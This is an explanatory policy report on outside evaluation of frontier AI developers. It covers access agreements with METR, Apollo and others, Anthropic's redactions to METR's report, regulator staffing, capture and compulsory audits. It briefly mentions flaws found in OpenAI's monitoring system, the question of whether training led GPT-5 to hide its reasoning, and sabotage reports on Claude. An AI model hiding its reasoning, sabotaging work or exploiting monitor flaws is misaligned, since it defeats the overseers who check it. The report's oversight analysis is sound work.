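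CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes the terms under which two researchers examined the system. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff, but OpenAI accompanied them on site and required them to use its devices. They found several new vulnerabilities and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public received only a broad summary, and the researchers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted. OpenAI said it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but the researchers had not verified this and would need to return to do so.

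On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the four organisations can see model checkpoints, source code, training and evaluation data, and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. They can also talk to the researchers and engineers who did the work. An assessor could use this material to investigate some of the points that METR could only ask about for GPT-5, such as whether training had encouraged the model to hide its reasoning.

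*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, argues that these agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. The assessors have no access to Slack, OpenAI limits whom they can talk to, and none of the projects covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. The projects are also short, with four months for Apollo's team of six and six weeks for Transluce. METR will begin with one large training run, although it had proposed a broader survey of misaligned behaviour. OpenAI calls this a first phase and plans further work. By late November it had given outsiders unusually good access to selected subjects, but not the general access that an employee has.

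Apollo has also agreed to publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

This rule has advantages, because an engineer's casual remark may be wrong and an attestation makes the company responsible for the claim. But requiring an attestation also gives the company time to choose safer wording, or to refuse. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that her team stopped checking part of the training data in June. Apollo could not publish the remark by itself, but could use it to find the relevant logs and publish what it found there, unless OpenAI redacted that too.

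### What Anthropic removed, and why

Anthropic's heavy redactions to METR's report of 5 November caused a more public disagreement. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, defended them in a post, which ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He said the details were commercially sensitive and giving other developers a "roadmap" would worsen the risks that concern METR. He accepted that the cuts made it "harder for others to check METR's work" but thought Anthropic was right to make them.

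The cuts came shortly before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, and the planned sale gave it another reason to protect its secrets. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing evidence was dangerous to publish and how much was only commercially valuable.

*Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, published by uncutnews.ch, includes a German translation of METR's account of the redactions. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether those conclusions relied on the redacted material. METR added a table of important evidence showing what it could and could not discuss. It said that clearly describing some of the redactions would itself have revealed sensitive information.

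METR said that it had found no convincing evidence of a bottleneck that would significantly slow Anthropic's progress within 12 months, but that it might have missed one. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the analysis of the bottlenecks. Other specialists therefore cannot check whether METR missed anything.

Anthropic could reduce this problem by giving the full report to a second confidential reader, such as the UK AI Security Institute. That reader would publish only its opinion on whether the evidence supported the conclusions and whether the cuts were necessary. METR did something similar when it compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. The Commission could also request the full report if needed to assess compliance with the AI Act.

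Each extra reader increases the risk of a leak. In 2026 attackers stole one of METR's access keys for public models and later probed its public systems, though METR believes they reached no sensitive information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, and at the strictest, METR restricts information even among its own staff. This protects developers, but it may also keep the information from a colleague who would have noticed a mistake.

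Assessors' right to publish varies between agreements. The companies that took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had no right to approve it, which METR called a meaningful improvement. But METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that June. A law could give every assessor the same minimum rights without case-by-case negotiation.

### Finding people who can read the evidence

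Access is of little use to a regulator whose staff cannot interpret what they find. Christoph says the AI Office has few staff and that there are even fewer qualified independent evaluators. By comparison, he says, the Commission's team for the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience from competition cases. He also warns that a planned reform of EU digital law would give the AI Office more duties.

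AI Office staff will also have to make technical decisions that the rules leave open. The EU's Code of Practice calls for developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that it does not define the term. They found that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. An official who has never tested a model may not know which of these limits will make a result unreliable.

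Public testing institutes have more relevant experience. In a survey response published in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given the US and UK institutes early access to its o3 model for their own tests. An institute can therefore supply a regulator with people who have worked with unreleased models, even if it received those models by agreement with the developer.

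The Frontier Model Forum, an AI developers' industry body, acknowledges that few outside organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports strong national institutions, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, that can develop expertise and evaluate leading models. Companies may prefer a well-informed regulator because it will ask for fewer irrelevant documents, but it will also be less likely to accept vague answers.

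Money is a smaller obstacle for METR, which raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It relies on donations, but developers also give it free access and tokens. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* already mentioned free computing credits from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. METR or a government could pay to use released models instead, but neither could buy access to an unreleased model if the developer refused. Paying for credits would therefore remove only part of the dependence on developers.

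### Hiring former insiders

A regulator can gain expertise quickly by hiring people from the developers. Someone who has run evaluations at OpenAI knows which logs they normally produce and would notice if one were missing. If a developer says "we could not reconstruct the times", she can tell colleagues whether that is reasonable or whether an engineer could do it in an afternoon. The UK AI Security Institute recruited Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and he became its chief scientist.

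Public salaries make it difficult for regulators to hire their own experts. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, well under half the median pay that engineers at Anthropic have reported. A regulator may attract people who care about the work or have already earned enough, but it cannot expect to compete for everyone it needs.

Former insiders may still hold shares or hope to return to the industry. Officials also leave for AI companies, as Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, did when she joined Anthropic in 2025. An official who expects to do the same may hesitate to accuse a future employer of misleading the government.

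Shared assumptions are harder to detect than financial stakes. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues studied regulatory capture, in which industry influence leads to policy that harms the public interest. They held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, none of whom worked for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

| How industry may influence policy | Interviews that identified it |
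|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academics | 10 |
| Managing the information that policymakers receive | 9 |
| Policymakers' respect for the industry's status | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most of the experts interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. The study dealt with how governments make rules, and its figures count experts' opinions, so they don't measure how often an investigator adopts a developer's view. But an official could be influenced in the same way. If everyone on a regulator's technical team learned the job at OpenAI, they might accept its definition of a "cyber evaluation" without asking what the definition leaves out.

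Refusing to hire former insiders would be a poor solution, because the regulator would then have to ask current ones instead. Wei and colleagues stress that industry can provide expertise that regulators need, and that industry influence counts as capture only if it harms the public interest. They recommend building expertise in government and civil society, and funding from outside the industry.

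A regulator can control its staff's more obvious conflicts of interest. US federal employees generally may not work on a matter that affects shares they own. For a year after they join, they normally stay out of matters involving a former employer if people could reasonably doubt their impartiality. These rules reduce bias, but they may also bar the person who best understands OpenAI's logs from working on an OpenAI case. A former Google engineer could take the case instead and ask the barred colleague general questions about how such logs work. A team that also includes academics and people from other industries is more likely to question what the engineers take for granted.

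### Compulsory audits

State lawmakers have also considered requiring regular outside audits. An early example was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year and give them the unredacted material needed for the audit. Developers would have chosen their own auditors, as the factories in Gujarat did when their auditors reported false pollution readings.

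California's AB 1405, introduced in 2025, would create a state register of AI auditors and set rules for their conduct. A register could exclude people with a record of dishonest work, but registration alone does not make an auditor independent of a client. Illinois's SB 315 also deals with audits of developers. Such audits will reduce the reliance on insiders more if the developer cannot replace an auditor after a critical report and the auditor can choose which records and staff to examine.

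Financial auditing offers a possible compromise. Under a 2002 US law, a committee of independent directors chooses the auditor of a company listed on an American stock exchange. The company pays, and a separate board inspects the auditor's work. An AI law could follow this model, although directors usually own shares in the company too. Or the state could assign auditors from its register and pay them, as in the Gujarat experiment.

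An auditor whose only task is to check whether a company follows its own safety policy may never ask whether the policy is adequate. The law would also have to let the auditor see raw records. METR lists the non-public evidence for its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report as existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. Much of this evidence consisted of explanations, so an auditor with a legal right to existing materials would still need people to answer questions.

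### The safeguards compared

The table shows what each safeguard would change for an investigator. The costs are judgements based on the cases above, because nobody has measured them for AI developers.

| Safeguard | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Commission's own tests under Article 92 | On the developer's scores and descriptions of the model | On staff to reveal hidden tools and explain the history of training | Specialist officials, computing power, and a risk that weights leak |
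| Independent experts appointed by the Commission | On the developer's choice of evaluator | On a small group of specialists, many with ties to developers | Fees, vetting, and the loss of some of the most experienced people |
| Embedded evaluators, such as METR's team at Anthropic | On company witnesses and selected files | On the developer's continued permission, and on staff to say where to look | Risk to trade secrets, and several qualified people for each company |
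| Freedom to publish without approval | On the developer to report unfavourable conclusions | On the assessor's judgement, if redactions remove the evidence | Disputes over redactions, and some risk of helping competitors |
| A second confidential reader | On a single assessor's reading of redacted evidence | On both readers to be competent and independent | More time, and another organisation that could leak |
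| Former insiders on the regulator's staff | On current employees to explain labels, logs and normal practice | On their impartiality, and on current staff for recent changes | High salaries, and people who cannot work on some cases |
| Compulsory audits with state-assigned auditors | On the developer's goodwill to admit an auditor | On staff to explain the records, and on the law's definition of an audit | A levy or public money, and regular work for the developer |
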